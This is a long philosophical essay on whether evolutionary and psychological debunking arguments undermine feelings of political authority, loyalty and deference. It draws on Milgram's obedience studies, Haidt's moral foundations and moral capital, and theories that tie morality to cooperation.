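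Conformity is sometimes a good guide too. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. About three quarters of them went along at least once, although about 68 per cent of the answers given under this pressure were independent (Lönnqvist 2026, *Manufacturing Pessimism*). Huemer reports that most participants saw the right answer but assumed they must be mistaken because so many others disagreed. This was sensible, since other people's eyesight is usually good evidence about lines. Agreement is much weaker evidence when people have copied their views from one another, and belief in the state's authority probably spreads largely in this way.

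### Milgram's experiments

Huemer's main evidence for a drive to obey comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men in and around New Haven for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man drew lots with an accomplice posing as another volunteer, and a rigged draw always made the accomplice the "learner" and the participant the "teacher". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room. He then had to read out word pairs and give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and then "XXX".

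The learner received no shocks, but the teacher didn't know this. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four fixed prods, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Of the 40 men, 26 (65 per cent) continued to the maximum shock, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled and groaned as they went on. Fourteen psychology students asked to predict the result had guessed, on average, that about one person in a hundred would continue to the maximum.

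Milgram ran more than twenty versions of the experiment, and the usually quoted obedience rate of 65 per cent comes from only one of them. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6 per cent went to 450 volts, though the rate depended heavily on how the experiment was arranged.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 |
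| Learner pounds on the wall but doesn't cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Another volunteer, not the experimenter, suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

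When participants could choose the shock level themselves, almost none gave the maximum, so they weren't simply cruel. They also didn't obey just anyone. Few followed a fellow volunteer's suggestions, and in the pooled analysis the experimenter's legitimacy was one of eight features that reliably affected obedience.

Some of Milgram's original evidence is doubtful. He reported that nearly all his participants believed the shocks were real, but Lönnqvist describes archival work according to which many doubted it and interviewers pressed them to explain themselves in terms of obedience. People still obey in experiments of this kind, though. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shortened version in Poland that stopped at 150 volts, and told participants at least three times that they could leave. In the condition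 closest to Milgram's, 36 of 40 people pressed every switch, and none said afterwards that they had doubted the shocks.

Huemer concludes that people have a drive to obey authority figures even when their commands are obviously wrong. Milgram's experiments support this, but they measured what people did, while Huemer is trying to explain what people believe. Milgram says that participants often acted against their own values. One businessman muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" and carried on to the end, which suggests he didn't think the experimenter was entitled to his obedience. To get from this behaviour to a belief in authority, Huemer has to appeal to cognitive dissonance, which leads people who have obeyed to think they ought to have.

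### Whether the participants were obeying

In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of the pooled analysis) and Reicher say they think Milgram's participants heard two people make incompatible demands and sided with the one they identified with more, rather than obeying blindly. In their view, those who went on, whom they call "engaged followers", did so because they believed in the scientific project and took the experimenter to represent it.

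Their best evidence is how participants responded to the prods. Participants tended to go on when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they had no choice, the only prod that is plainly an order. After the study, Milgram praised the participants for their contribution to science, and one replied that he was "happy to have been of service". The historical evidence is similar. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed that he had followed orders, but he disobeyed his superior Himmler when he thought Himmler insufficiently committed to the killing.

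Grzyb and Dolinski are not convinced by the engaged followership theory. They note that the final prod broke a promise that participants could leave whenever they liked, so people may have refused because of the broken promise and not because they were given an order. They also cite their recent experiment, in which people obeyed just as much when the study was a commercial marketing test as when it was for science. Experiments by the theory's defenders are inconclusive as well. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told some participants that an online task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They expected neuroscience, the more prestigious field, to attract more followers, and it did in two studies but not in a third.

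Other researchers, whose work Grzyb and Dolinski describe, think participants mainly dreaded a confrontation. In versions where people could stop without openly defying the experimenter, about 11 per cent on average went to the end, compared with about 55 per cent where they had to defy him openly.

Huemer's argument is strongest if Milgram was right, since people who feel bound by any insistent authority would feel bound by a government with no right to rule. If Milgram's subjects obeyed out of embarrassment, the experiments are weak evidence about political authority, because someone too polite to walk out of a laboratory may have no view about her duty to the state. Embarrassment also can't explain why people at home with nobody to confront think they ought to pay their taxes.

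If Haslam and Reicher are right, the experiments aren't evidence of a belief in authority in Huemer's sense. Engaged followers obey because they think the cause is good, whereas content-independent authority is supposed to bind people who think the cause is bad. Their judgement may even be partly sound, since the men who trusted a Yale laboratory not to let a volunteer die were correct. But this reading doesn't help defend obedience in general, since Eichmann believed in his cause too. It makes the followers' obedience look more like a form of loyalty, so a critic would have to ask how people come to identify with a leader's cause, and whether they would have done so if the cause had been vicious.

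### Dominance and prestige

Milgram's experimenter had no way of punishing anyone who refused, so the obedience of his participants fits badly with the idea that people side with those who have power over them. It suggests there is more than one kind of deference. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish *dominance*, which rests on force or the threat of it, from *prestige*, which is deference that people give freely.

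*The evolution of prestige* explains prestige by the need to learn. It argues that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Copying works better at close quarters, so on this account learners also evolved a tendency to ingratiate themselves with the people they had chosen as models. A young hunter who carries the best tracker's gear and laughs at his jokes is in effect offering deference in exchange for the chance to learn from him.

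The two origins have different implications for a debunking argument. Fear of a dominant man is a fairly good guide to whether he can hurt you, but no guide to whether he is entitled to give orders. Deference to a skilled person is a response to skill, so any account of how it evolved has to mention that the people who received it tended to be good at something, just as an account of how eyesight evolved has to mention things animals needed to see, such as cliffs. Kahane's epistemic premise therefore doesn't hold for the young hunter's belief that the tracker knows what he is doing.

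It is also often reasonable to follow such a person against one's own judgement. Suppose a walker and her guide each judge which of two mountain paths is safe. The guide is right 90 times in 100 and the walker 60 times, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 42 times in 100, and the guide will be right in 36 of those cases. So when they disagree, the walker should take the guide's path, even if the guide has no time to explain. To that extent an expert's word is content-independent, as the law is usually thought to be.

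But this gives the walker a reason to believe the path is safe. If she ignores the guide she is foolish, but she wrongs no one unless other people depend on her. The guide's skill also covers only mountains, whereas a state claims authority over nearly everything. And people recognize skill by outward signs, which are easy to fake. The man who gave the orders in Milgram's laboratory was a high-school biology teacher in a grey technician's coat. The vaulted ceilings and raised benches that Huemer describes may work the same way, since an incompetent government can afford them as easily as a competent one.

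The son's father might be either kind of authority. If the son sat down as a child because his father would otherwise have hit him, his lingering sense that he ought to sit down is weak evidence that he should. If his father taught him his trade and usually gave him good advice, the feeling has a better source, but good advice about carpentry is no reason to defer to him about where to sit at a wedding.

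### Reasons to obey that don't depend on the feeling

Several reasons to obey would remain even if nobody felt a duty to. The simplest is coordination. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who keeps to the left will probably kill somebody, and she can see this even if she has no respect for the legislature. Huemer accepts that governments provide useful coordinating rules, but replies that one person's obedience usually makes no difference to whether the state can keep providing its benefits. This is true of most taxpayers, but the driver's disobedience is dangerous whether or not it affects the state.

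Fairness might still give taxpayers a duty to pay. Someone who loses a vote on a shared expense seems to cheat the others if she refuses to pay but would have expected them to pay had she won. Huemer objects that people who disagree with a policy don't act unfairly by refusing to cooperate with it, and that obeying many laws has nothing to do with the benefits that are supposed to justify the state. The objection is much stronger against a law that forbids a private vice than against a tax that pays for a flood barrier, because the barrier protects the dissenter's house too.

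Expertise supports some laws too. Few people can work out how much steel a bridge needs, so most have good reason to follow the building code. Emergencies can justify force. Huemer allows that a passenger in a sinking lifeboat may force the others to bail, but he denies that this entitles her to keep giving them useless or harmful orders.

None of these reasons supports authority with all the features on Huemer's list. They justify obeying some laws, but only while those laws serve their purpose, and they would sometimes justify obeying a competent person with no official position. They still justify much ordinary obedience. Huemer thinks that laws protecting individual rights are justified, and that violent resistance to unjust laws is usually wrong because it tends to harm innocent people without achieving its aims. But he also thinks that juries should refuse to convict people under unjust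 laws.

People can feel a duty to obey even when none of these reasons applies. A pedestrian who crosses an empty road against a red light at three in the morning, with a clear view and nobody watching, may feel slightly guilty, although she has endangered no one and taken advantage of no one. Her guilt probably comes from a habit, possibly a good one, because people in a hurry are poor judges of when a road is clear. Some defenders of authority say more generally that habits of deference keep societies orderly. That would be a reason to keep the habit, but it wouldn't make her guilt evidence that she did wrong on this occasion. Huemer's mechanisms explain the guilt well enough without supposing that she did.

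The case against the son rests less on his disobedience than on his humiliating his father in public and spoiling a party that other people had worked for. If he had said nothing rude and quietly gone for a walk when his father ordered him to sit down for no reason, some people would still feel that he had done something wrong. They would find it hard to say what, unless he owed his father something that he would not owe a stranger at the next table.

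## The case that binding intuitions earn their authority by what they do

Someone who thinks the son did wrong even when he left quietly may be unable to name any harm his walk did to his father. Defenders of binding intuitions often reply that she should consider the group instead. Families, congregations and countries hold together partly because their members don't weigh every request on its merits. On this view, an intuition that discourages such weighing deserves some trust because it helps the group over the years, even if it achieves nothing on a particular afternoon.

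### Moral capital

Haidt defines a moral system by its function, as a set of values, norms, institutions and evolved mechanisms that together restrain selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. On this definition, a rule about bowing to elders belongs to morality if it helps people cooperate or restrains their selfishness, even if it protects no individual from harm. Haidt (2008) complained that moral psychologists had accepted one story about the modern world, in which individuals win their freedom, and neglected another, in which people lose their community and its moral authority. In the neglected story, morality is partly about "protecting groups, institutions, and souls".

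In *Can't We All Disagree More Constructively?*, a chapter of *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt starts with *social capital*, the ties among people and the trust that grows from them. Ultra-Orthodox Jewish diamond merchants, for example, trust one another with stones sent out for inspection, so they spend little on lawyers and guards. But Haidt thinks ties alone are not enough, so he introduces *moral capital*, the resources that sustain a moral community. A community has more moral capital when its norms, practices and institutions fit people's evolved psychology better and so help it limit selfishness. People on a small island may not need to lock their bicycles, while in a big city in the same country a cyclist who locks only the frame may lose the wheels.

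Haidt illustrates the idea with imaginary communes, each founded by 25 adults who know, like and trust one another. One prizes self-expression and tolerance, and another prizes conformity and loyalty. He thinks the tolerant commune might attract more recruits but expects the strict one to last longer, because it can restrain selfishness better.

Haidt admits that moral capital is not always good. A cult or a fascist nation can have plenty of it, and a community can use its efficiency to harm other communities. Under his definition, each group decides which behaviour counts as virtuous, so moral capital measures how well a group gets its members to live up to its standards, even if those standards are terrible.

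Haidt therefore doesn't claim that whatever binds a group is right. The philosopher Tamsin Shaw had accused several psychologists of judging moral beliefs by whether they promote cooperation. Haidt and Steven Pinker denied this in a letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that cooperation helps to explain how feelings such as trust and guilt might have evolved but isn't the test of whether behaviour is truly moral. Haidt also pointed out that he had written in his book that the functional definition "cannot stand alone as a normative definition". He and Pinker concede a good deal to the debunkers. They list outrage over blasphemy and insults to monarchs, and revulsion against homosexuality and racial mixing, among the gut reactions that people have had to give up. Most of these are binding intuitions, though the list also includes callousness toward slaves.

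### Utilitarianism for creatures that need groups

Haidt therefore needs some other standard, and for laws and public policies he chooses utilitarianism, though he says he doesn't know which ethical theory is best for people's private lives. He calls his version *Durkheimian* after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought that people need to belong to a group with a shared moral order. Haidt describes human beings as 90 per cent chimpanzee and 10 per cent bee, meaning that we are mostly self-interested but can't flourish without "healthy hives". So a legislator who wants the greatest total good has to consider how a law will affect families, churches and towns as well as the individuals in them.

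Haidt also prefers *rule utilitarianism*, which means choosing the rules that will do the most good in the long run instead of judging each act by its own results. This helps with cases in which nobody is harmed. Suppose 100 diplomats are each tempted to sell a secret, and each believes that the rival government already has it, but ten are wrong. A sale is worth 1 unit to the diplomat, and a harmful one does 50 units of damage to her country. If the rule lets diplomats sell whenever they think it harmless, they gain 100 between them and their country loses 500. A flat ban is much better, although it forbids 90 harmless sales. A rule utilitarian can say that a diplomat did wrong even if her own sale harmed nobody.

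This is a better answer than most defences of loyalty can offer, but it justifies loyalty by a calculation that would come out the same if nobody had any feelings about traitors. People who value loyalty on these terms also value it only conditionally. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory of moral development Haidt rejects, held a similar view. As Graham and colleagues describe it, the most advanced moral thinkers accept authority and loyalty only so far as these promote justice. Haidt replaces justice with the general good, but loyalty is still subordinate. The intuition itself counts as evidence only if there is some reason to think that people tend to feel loyal to the rules the calculation would justify.

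### Inherited practice

Conservatives have a traditional reason for thinking so, which Haidt encountered in an anthology edited by the historian Jerry Muller. Muller distinguishes conservatism from orthodoxy. Orthodox believers want society to conform to a moral order beyond it, and may demand radical change to achieve this. Conservatives in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, defend existing institutions because they think these make people happier. They argue that people behave badly without constraints, and that reasoning from first principles makes them overconfident. In their view, institutions develop gradually and people come to respect them, but they work less well if reformers treat them as arbitrary conveniences.

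On this view, someone's feeling that she ought to defer to a custom may draw on more experience than she could gather herself. Kass makes a similar claim about repugnance. Larry Arnhart, a political theorist who writes the blog Darwinian Conservatism, adds evolution to the argument. He traces morality to human nature instead of to God or pure reason, and thinks all five of Haidt's original foundations are defensible. He thinks it is utopian to expect people to live purely as individuals, because such a life wouldn't satisfy them.

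Arnhart's position avoids the argument from origin, which assumes that there is a moral truth independent of human attitudes that evolution could have missed. But it leaves him with less to say to people whose binding intuitions are monstrous. He acknowledges that the Nazis were dangerous because their moral feeling was deep, not because they lacked it, and remarks that military force defeated them, not moral argument. That is historically true, but it doesn't explain what the Nazis had got wrong.

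A custom may last for centuries because people can live with it or because those who suffer from it have no power to end it. Female circumcision was a sacred custom in some African communities until women there chose to give it up, a case that Darwinian Conservatism takes from Haidt's work. Haidt also says that conservatives often fail to notice certain victims and to restrain powerful interests. So a custom's age is better evidence of its value when the people it harmed also had a say in keeping it. Even when age is good evidence, it mainly supports reforming slowly and watching the results. Not knowing which customs matter is a reason to be careful with all of them, but not a reason to think they all matter.

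### What the communes can show

The communes in Haidt's thought experiment have real counterparts. The anthropologist Richard Sosis, partly in work with Eric Bressler, compared religious and secular communes of the nineteenth century to see which survived. According to Haidt, belief in gods and costly religious rituals were crucial to a commune's success, while secular communes struggled much more to get members to follow their norms. This is some of the best evidence for the functional defence, because it concerns whole communities that lived by different rules.

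It is still hard to know how much the rules themselves achieved. Suppose that committed people founded 40 communes and half-hearted people founded another 40, and that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second adopted strict rules. Suppose also that the rules have no effect, so half of the committed communes and a tenth of the half-hearted ones last 20 years, however strict they are. Then 16 of the 40 strict communes would last 20 years, compared with 8 of the 40 others, because committed founders were more likely to adopt strict rules.

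| | Founded by committed people | Founded by half-hearted people | Lasted 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict communes | 30 (15 lasted) | 10 (1 lasted) | 16 of 40 |
| Lax communes | 10 (5 lasted) | 30 (3 lasted) | 8 of 40 |

The strict communes survive twice as often, although strictness did not help them survive. A historian could correct for this only by finding a separate measure of the founders' commitment.

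Strict rules may also work by keeping people out. Someone who only wants free meals won't join a commune that makes him give up alcohol and pray before dawn. This would be a real effect, but it wouldn't carry over to a country, which gets most of its members by birth and can't screen them. It also differs from the effect Haidt expects, which is that strictness makes existing members less selfish.

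Survival is an imperfect measure of success, too. A commune might break up because its members quarrelled or because they found better lives elsewhere, and one that lasts may do so because its members have nowhere to go. If belief in watchful gods largely explains why some communes lasted, the evidence supports the benefits of that belief more directly than those of loyalty or deference, so a secular defender of binding intuitions can't simply rely on it.

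### Moral truths as truths about cooperation

Haidt stops short of saying that what sustains cooperation is therefore right. The philosophers Sterelny and Fraser (2017) go further in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, arguing that moral truths are truths about cooperation. On their account, a moral maxim is true if it belongs to a set of norms that would bring a community large, stable gains from cooperation, distributed well enough that nearly everyone has a reason to keep cooperating. More than one set may qualify, and the best ones depend on a community's size and way of life. But a community cannot make a norm true by believing in it.

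If this is right, evolution was not entirely off-track, because it equipped people to notice the facts that make moral beliefs true. Sterelny and Fraser describe several ways this could happen. A child who shares her food sees the other child's pleasure and is pleased herself, so she learns to value sharing. People who live among neighbours with different norms can see who has reliable friends and who is caught up in a feud. In the past, communities whose norms kept the peace did better than others, so their norms spread. In each case, people would have believed something else if the facts about cooperation had been different. For example, Sterelny and Fraser conjecture that people would feel differently about cruelty if humans could cooperate only by supporting cruel punishments.

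Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking with ancient astronomy. Mediterranean peoples in AD 200 were wrong about nearly every general question, such as whether the sun was a planet, but they navigated and kept calendars successfully because they could identify the stars and knew how the stars moved. Beliefs about witches, by contrast, corresponded to nothing real. Burning witches didn't stop crops from failing. Even if it drew the survivors closer together, which Sterelny and Fraser doubt, it would have worked equally well if people had persecuted their victims for having tainted blood or for being alien zombies.

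This comparison suggests testing a binding intuition by asking whether its content matters to its success. The feeling that nobody should abandon a partner in danger seems to pass, because people who abandon their partners lose them, whatever their society calls the offence. A rule that members must wear a certain hat probably fails, because any hat would do. Many purity rules seem similarly arbitrary, but not all of them. Some Amazonian peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that feed on other fish, and those fish do contain high concentrations of toxins. Sterelny and Fraser count this as only a slight vindication, because the rule is useful but inflexible. They would see a stronger one if the people could recognize the toxin wherever it occurred.

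Sterelny and Fraser call their vindication of morality partial. They point out that norms also signal who belongs to the community and sharpen the division between members and outsiders. The powerful may also use norms to exploit everyone else. Above all, people have a reason to adopt whatever norms their neighbours have, good or bad. Where custom forbids social contact between men and women, a man who ignores the rule will seem strange and unpredictable, and his neighbours will expect him to think the rule right as well as obey it.

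Critics suspect that loyalty, authority and purity intuitions serve these functions. On Sterelny and Fraser's theory, we should therefore expect binding intuitions to do worse than intuitions against cruelty, although loyalty between partners may do very well. They also think that moral intuitions may have tracked cooperation better among small and fairly equal bands of foragers than in the first states, where elites had more control. This gives the mismatch argument a clear account of what the intuitions were once right about, which Greene's version lacks.

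One objection is that facts about what helps people cooperate are not moral facts. Evolving Thoughts' *Morality and evolution 2* raises it against Sterelny and Fraser while agreeing with most of what they say. It argues that people treat "murder is wrong" as an end in itself, whereas the advantages of cooperation are only natural facts about human beings. An intelligent reptile with no social life might be worse off cooperating. Sterelny and Fraser accept that moral facts have no built-in power to motivate. People care about them because evolution and upbringing made them care, and they go on caring even when it doesn't benefit them. Sterelny and Fraser also argue that two things can be identical without anyone having noticed, as water and H₂O were.

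But an identity of that kind needs evidence, and the evidence is mixed. The identity explains why fairness and trustworthiness matter, but it has trouble with duties towards those who can't cooperate. Most people think it is wrong to torment a dying man who will never be anyone's partner again. Sterelny and Fraser can say that the best set of norms includes a general rule against cruelty, and that the dying man benefits from it. But this makes his claim on us depend on the rule's usefulness to other people, which seems the wrong explanation.

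The philosopher Philip Kitcher has a less ambitious theory. As Sterelny describes it, Kitcher vindicates morality as an essential social technology, not as a way of tracking facts. A debunker could accept much of this, because loyalty could be indispensable as a tool without tracking facts. If so, feelings of loyalty are no evidence that the diplomat did wrong.

It also matters whether an intuition still works once people understand its function. Sterelny and Fraser think that religious belief makes people behave well only while they don't know why they have it, whereas moral norms can survive the knowledge. Parents openly appeal to the function of norms when they ask their children what would happen if everyone behaved like that. Some binding intuitions seem to survive this knowledge better than others. A climber can understand why nobody should abandon a partner and feel the obligation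 just as strongly. But Haidt has called God a "coordination and commitment device", and as Darwinian Conservatism notes, no true believer could accept that as the whole story. A congregation that came to accept it would probably lose some of its reverence and cohesion.

### Loyalty and deference without purity

Oliver Curry also thinks that morality evolved for cooperation, but he objects that Haidt and his colleagues drew up their list of foundations without a theory of cooperation. In Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, he starts instead from *game theory*, the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. He finds at least seven types of situation in which both sides can gain, and calls the resulting theory *morality as cooperation*.

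| Problem | What people come to value |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources with relatives | Caring for family, avoiding incest |
| Acting together for mutual advantage | Loyalty and solidarity |
| Exchanging favours over time | Trust, gratitude, making amends |
| Settling contests by displays of strength | Bravery and generosity |
| Settling contests by displays of submission | Humility and deference |
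| Dividing a disputed resource | Fair shares |
| Recognizing who had something first | Respect for property |

Curry's list of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour includes loyalty and deference but not purity. He argues that avoiding germs is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators is, and he quotes Haidt's side calling purity an "odd corner" of morality because it isn't about how we treat other people. He and his colleagues looked for the seven kinds of behaviour in 60 societies and concluded that people all over the world consider them good.

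This finding counts against the suspicion that loyalty and deference are merely a conservative taste. It does less to show that they are justified because, by Parfit's argument, agreement is not evidence if evolution would have produced it anyway. The finding also covers only whether people approve of helping their group and deferring to superiors in general, not how far they think a person should go when the help harms outsiders or the superior is wrong.

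Deference shows how much the word "cooperation" can cover. Suppose two men want a prize worth 10. The stronger would win a fight, but each would lose 6 by fighting, so he would end with 4 and the weaker man with −6. If the weaker man gives way, they end with 10 and 0. Both are better off than if they had fought, so in Curry's sense this is cooperation. But sharing the prize would give each man 5, which is also better for both than fighting. The weaker man's feeling that he ought to give way prevents the fight, but it leaves the stronger man with the whole prize. Sterelny and Fraser would ask whether such an arrangement is fair enough to last. Curry's classification doesn't include that question, so by itself it can't distinguish a legitimate superior from a bully.

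Purity may also deserve more credit than Curry allows. He explains why the intuition evolved, but something that evolved for one purpose can later serve another. Kelly thinks that disgust came to mark a group's boundary, and the communes' demanding rituals may have kept out people who weren't committed. Curry himself notes that purity tends to group with loyalty and authority in answers to Haidt's questionnaire, which would make sense if strict rules about food and sex were one way of showing loyalty. But in that case the rules are like the hat. A group needs some demanding rule, and almost any would do, so the group's success doesn't support the belief that the forbidden food is unclean.

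### Insiders and outsiders

What is useful to a group may harm people outside it. According to Edge's *Jonathan Haidt and the Moral Matrix* (2011), Haidt says a Durkheimian society would put "loyalty to one’s groups over concerns for out-groups". Anyone who defends binding intuitions by their usefulness has to explain why people in the out-groups should accept this.

Sterelny and Fraser's theory leaves the matter open, because it concerns norms that promote stable cooperation within a group. In the earlier example with tokens, two groups want the same prize, and each gains by fighting, whatever the other does. If we consider each group separately, the norms that serve it best require its members to contribute to the fight, so each has a true morality that requires it to attack the other. If we count both groups together, the best norms require them to share. The theory favours peace only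 if we start with the larger group, and the facts about cooperation don't settle which group to start with. Sterelny and Fraser could reply that most people now live in mixed societies and trade across borders, so few groups are really separate. This is a good answer for neighbours who need each other, but it offers little protection to a weak people who have nothing a strong one wants.

Group loyalty doesn't always harm outsiders. Public Discourse quotes Haidt's claim that religious people give more time, money and blood to help strangers than others do, which he regards as one of the least controversial measures of moral behaviour. If he is right, the habits people learn in a close community can extend beyond it. This doesn't show that loyalty causes the generosity, since generous people may be more likely to join churches. Haidt has also said we should expect religious people to give mainly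 to members of their own religion. Both claims can be true, because blood donors don't choose who receives their blood, while people who give through their own church often choose who benefits.

Arnhart's solution is tight communities inside a liberal state. He wants citizens to deal with one another as individuals under rules of care and fairness, and to find deeper solidarity in smaller groups. His example is a fundamentalist Baptist church in Massachusetts that Haidt often cites. Unlike the subjects of a theocracy, its members can leave, and the church can punish them only by shunning them. Darwinian Conservatism concedes that this arrangement has problems, for instance when communities want to enforce men's authority over women and children.

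This is a sensible answer to Haidt's worry about cults and fascist nations, but it changes what the binding intuitions have authority to do. The church may make demands in the name of loyalty and purity only because care and fairness set limits on those demands and take priority in a conflict. Being shunned may also be a severe penalty for someone whose whole family belongs. The arrangement doesn't help patriots much, because people don't join a nation as they join a church. The diplomat's loyalty to her country therefore can't get its authority from her freedom to leave.

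Some of what binding intuitions do can be done in other ways. Haidt says that diamond merchants from different communities would need more lawyers and security guards than the Orthodox merchants do. That extra expense lets more people take part, since a contract protects an honest merchant whatever his religion. Haidt recognizes the same tradeoff when he says that big cities give up some moral capital in return for diversity and creativity. His examples show that binding intuitions are often the more efficient way to get people to cooperate, but not that they are the only way.

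### Authoritarianism and dominance

Haidt presents loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns that liberals tend to overlook. With Graham and Brian Nosek, he asked more than two thousand visitors to a website to fill in the moral foundations questionnaire, some as themselves and some as they imagined a typical liberal or conservative would. Haidt reports that liberals were the least accurate, and that their biggest mistake was assuming that conservatives don't care much about harm and fairness. Critics of binding intuitions should therefore avoid caricaturing conservatives, although a critic who misunderstands conservatives can still be right about loyalty.

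The political psychologist John Jost and his colleagues object to the binding concerns themselves. They argue that people's scores on the binding foundations correlate with authoritarianism and with a preference for some groups ranking above others, and that these traits account for much of the moral difference between liberals and conservatives. If so, what Haidt calls a wider morality may partly be a wish to obey and to have others obey.

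Some of the overlap probably comes from the questions, since measures of authoritarianism and Haidt's questionnaire both include questions about obedience and respect for authority. A correlation alone also can't show which trait is mistaken. But Haidt's own account of authority gives the criticism some support. In a 2010 reply to questions on Econlib, he wrote that liberals often claim to respect authorities who have earned it, such as scientists, and he called this something of a pun. The authority he meant is related to dominance and submission, as in other primates. Deference to that kind of authority is less trustworthy because it responds to power rather than skill.

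Jost and others hold that people are motivated to defend existing social arrangements, a motive they call *system justification*. Liberals tend to see this motive as non-moral. In *Planet of the Durkheimians*, Haidt and Graham (2009) suggest that it may be better to call it a moral motive to protect society, groups, and constraints that are often, though not always, good for individuals.

If someone defends an institution because she wants to protect the people who rely on it, evidence that it harms them should weaken her support. If she defends it just as firmly after learning this, protecting people is probably not her main reason. Researchers could test this by telling people about an institution's results before asking whether they still feel bound to respect it. The findings could reflect badly on both conservatives and liberals, since liberals may be equally attached to institutions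 of their own.

Haidt adds that a person's politics depends partly on inborn temperament, with genes accounting for between a third and a half of the variation in political attitudes. He imagines a brother and sister who grow up in the same home. The brother, who is more sensitive to threats and less fond of novelty, becomes a pillar of his church. His sister goes to New York and campaigns for the children of illegal immigrants. If the brother should doubt his loyalty because of where it came from, his sister should doubt her suspicion of loyalty for the same reason.

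### Where Haidt and Greene disagree

Haidt and Greene agree more than their reputations suggest. Both use a utilitarian standard for public questions, and Haidt cites Greene's research as evidence that some strong intuitions respond to things nearly everyone considers irrelevant. They disagree about what to do with intuitions that hold a group together. Greene thinks the feelings that solve the Tragedy of the Commons help produce the Tragedy of Commonsense Morality, so groups in conflict should set them aside and reason. Haidt thinks reformers who disregard these feelings will use up moral capital without noticing, and he blames this for the failure of many liberal reforms and for the way communist revolutions usually end in despotism. The loss of moral capital may not explain all of this, particularly since communist revolutionaries also seized land and shot their opponents.

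Haidt's view of reasoning gives him a stronger reply to Greene. If people mostly reason like lawyers, negotiators who put their loyalties aside and calculate the general good will tend to conclude that it coincides with the good of their own side. Haidt quotes Bertrand Russell's claim that mankind has "never yet succeeded in enforcing cohesion by merely rational arguments". Greene can accept this about cohesion within a group, but the problem he wants to solve is conflict between groups, and more cohesion on each side doesn't solve it.

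Greene can also point out that Haidt relies on conscious reasoning. A legislator who wants to know whether a law will damage a community has to look at whether people in similar places kept trusting their neighbours and paying their taxes after such a law passed, since she can't find out from her feelings about it. If they did, Haidt has no utilitarian reason left to oppose the law. If they didn't, Greene has a reason to oppose or at least delay it, and he could accept that reason without sharing anyone's loyalty or reverence.

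## Does the argument also discredit care, fairness and all of morality?

Haidt and Greene both judge laws by the general good, and most critics of binding intuitions rely on a similar standard. When these critics call a traditional condemnation a mistake, or complain that patriots harm foreigners, they assume that suffering is bad and that people deserve fair treatment. But evolution probably helped produce these convictions too. According to the overreach objection, anyone who distrusts loyalty because of its evolutionary origin should also distrust care and fairness, and perhaps every moral belief.

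### How care and fairness evolved

Care is probably the easiest moral disposition to explain, since it began with parents protecting their children. Fairness helped people benefit from exchange, and it also gave others good reason to choose them as partners. Kumar and May's list of the concerns that evolution plausibly gave human beings includes compassion, reciprocity, fairness and the detection of cheats alongside loyalty.

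Cosker-Rowland describes how two beliefs about fairness might have spread. The first is that breaking an agreement is wrong in itself. People who can agree to divide up work and share food are more likely to survive, and they are more likely to keep their agreements if they hold this belief. The second is that offenders should be punished even when punishment does no good. People are less likely to break agreements in a community whose members believe this. Both beliefs would have helped our ancestors even if they were false. One of the better reasons to condemn the diplomat's harmless sale was that she might have sworn to keep her government's secrets. If evolution discredits loyalty, it may also discredit the belief behind this reason, that people should keep a promise even when breaking it would harm nobody.

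Care also resembles loyalty in favouring some people over others. Singer argues that if we must save a child drowning in a pond, we must also save children starving abroad, but most people feel a duty only to the child in the pond. Kumar and May cite experiments by Jay Musen that suggest people treat the two cases differently merely because one child is near and the others are far away.

A critic could answer that evolution can't explain why modern people have extended their concern to nearly everyone. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, thinks that it can, at least indirectly. He is responding to Huemer, who argues that societies around the world have converged on liberal values because people have come to recognize that these values are correct. Cofnas instead proposes that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and that as societies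 become richer, they get better at suppressing violence, which makes empathy easier and so encourages liberal beliefs. He argues that beliefs based on empathy have an evolutionary debunking explanation themselves, so the spread of liberalism is no evidence that liberalism is objectively true.

The explanation from self-interest is more damaging, because self-interest is a standard example of something that distorts belief. But it doesn't explain why some people support liberal causes at their own expense. The explanation from peace and prosperity is less clearly debunking. A man who no longer fears his neighbours may start to notice that they suffer as he does, and in that case peace has removed a distortion. The dispute is about whether empathy informs people or misleads them.

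### Running the argument backwards

Greene uses evolution to argue that people should do more for distant strangers. He asks us to suppose that starving children far away fail to move us only because our ancestors never dealt with anyone at such a distance. If so, he finds it uncomfortable to keep saying that we are perfectly justified in ignoring them. Kahane replies that we could remove the discomfort either by helping the distant children too or by no longer helping anyone. Evolution explains our concern for nearby children just as well as our indifference to distant ones. So an egoist could ask, in Greene's own style, why he should make sacrifices for others merely because an accident of evolution made him sensitive to their suffering.

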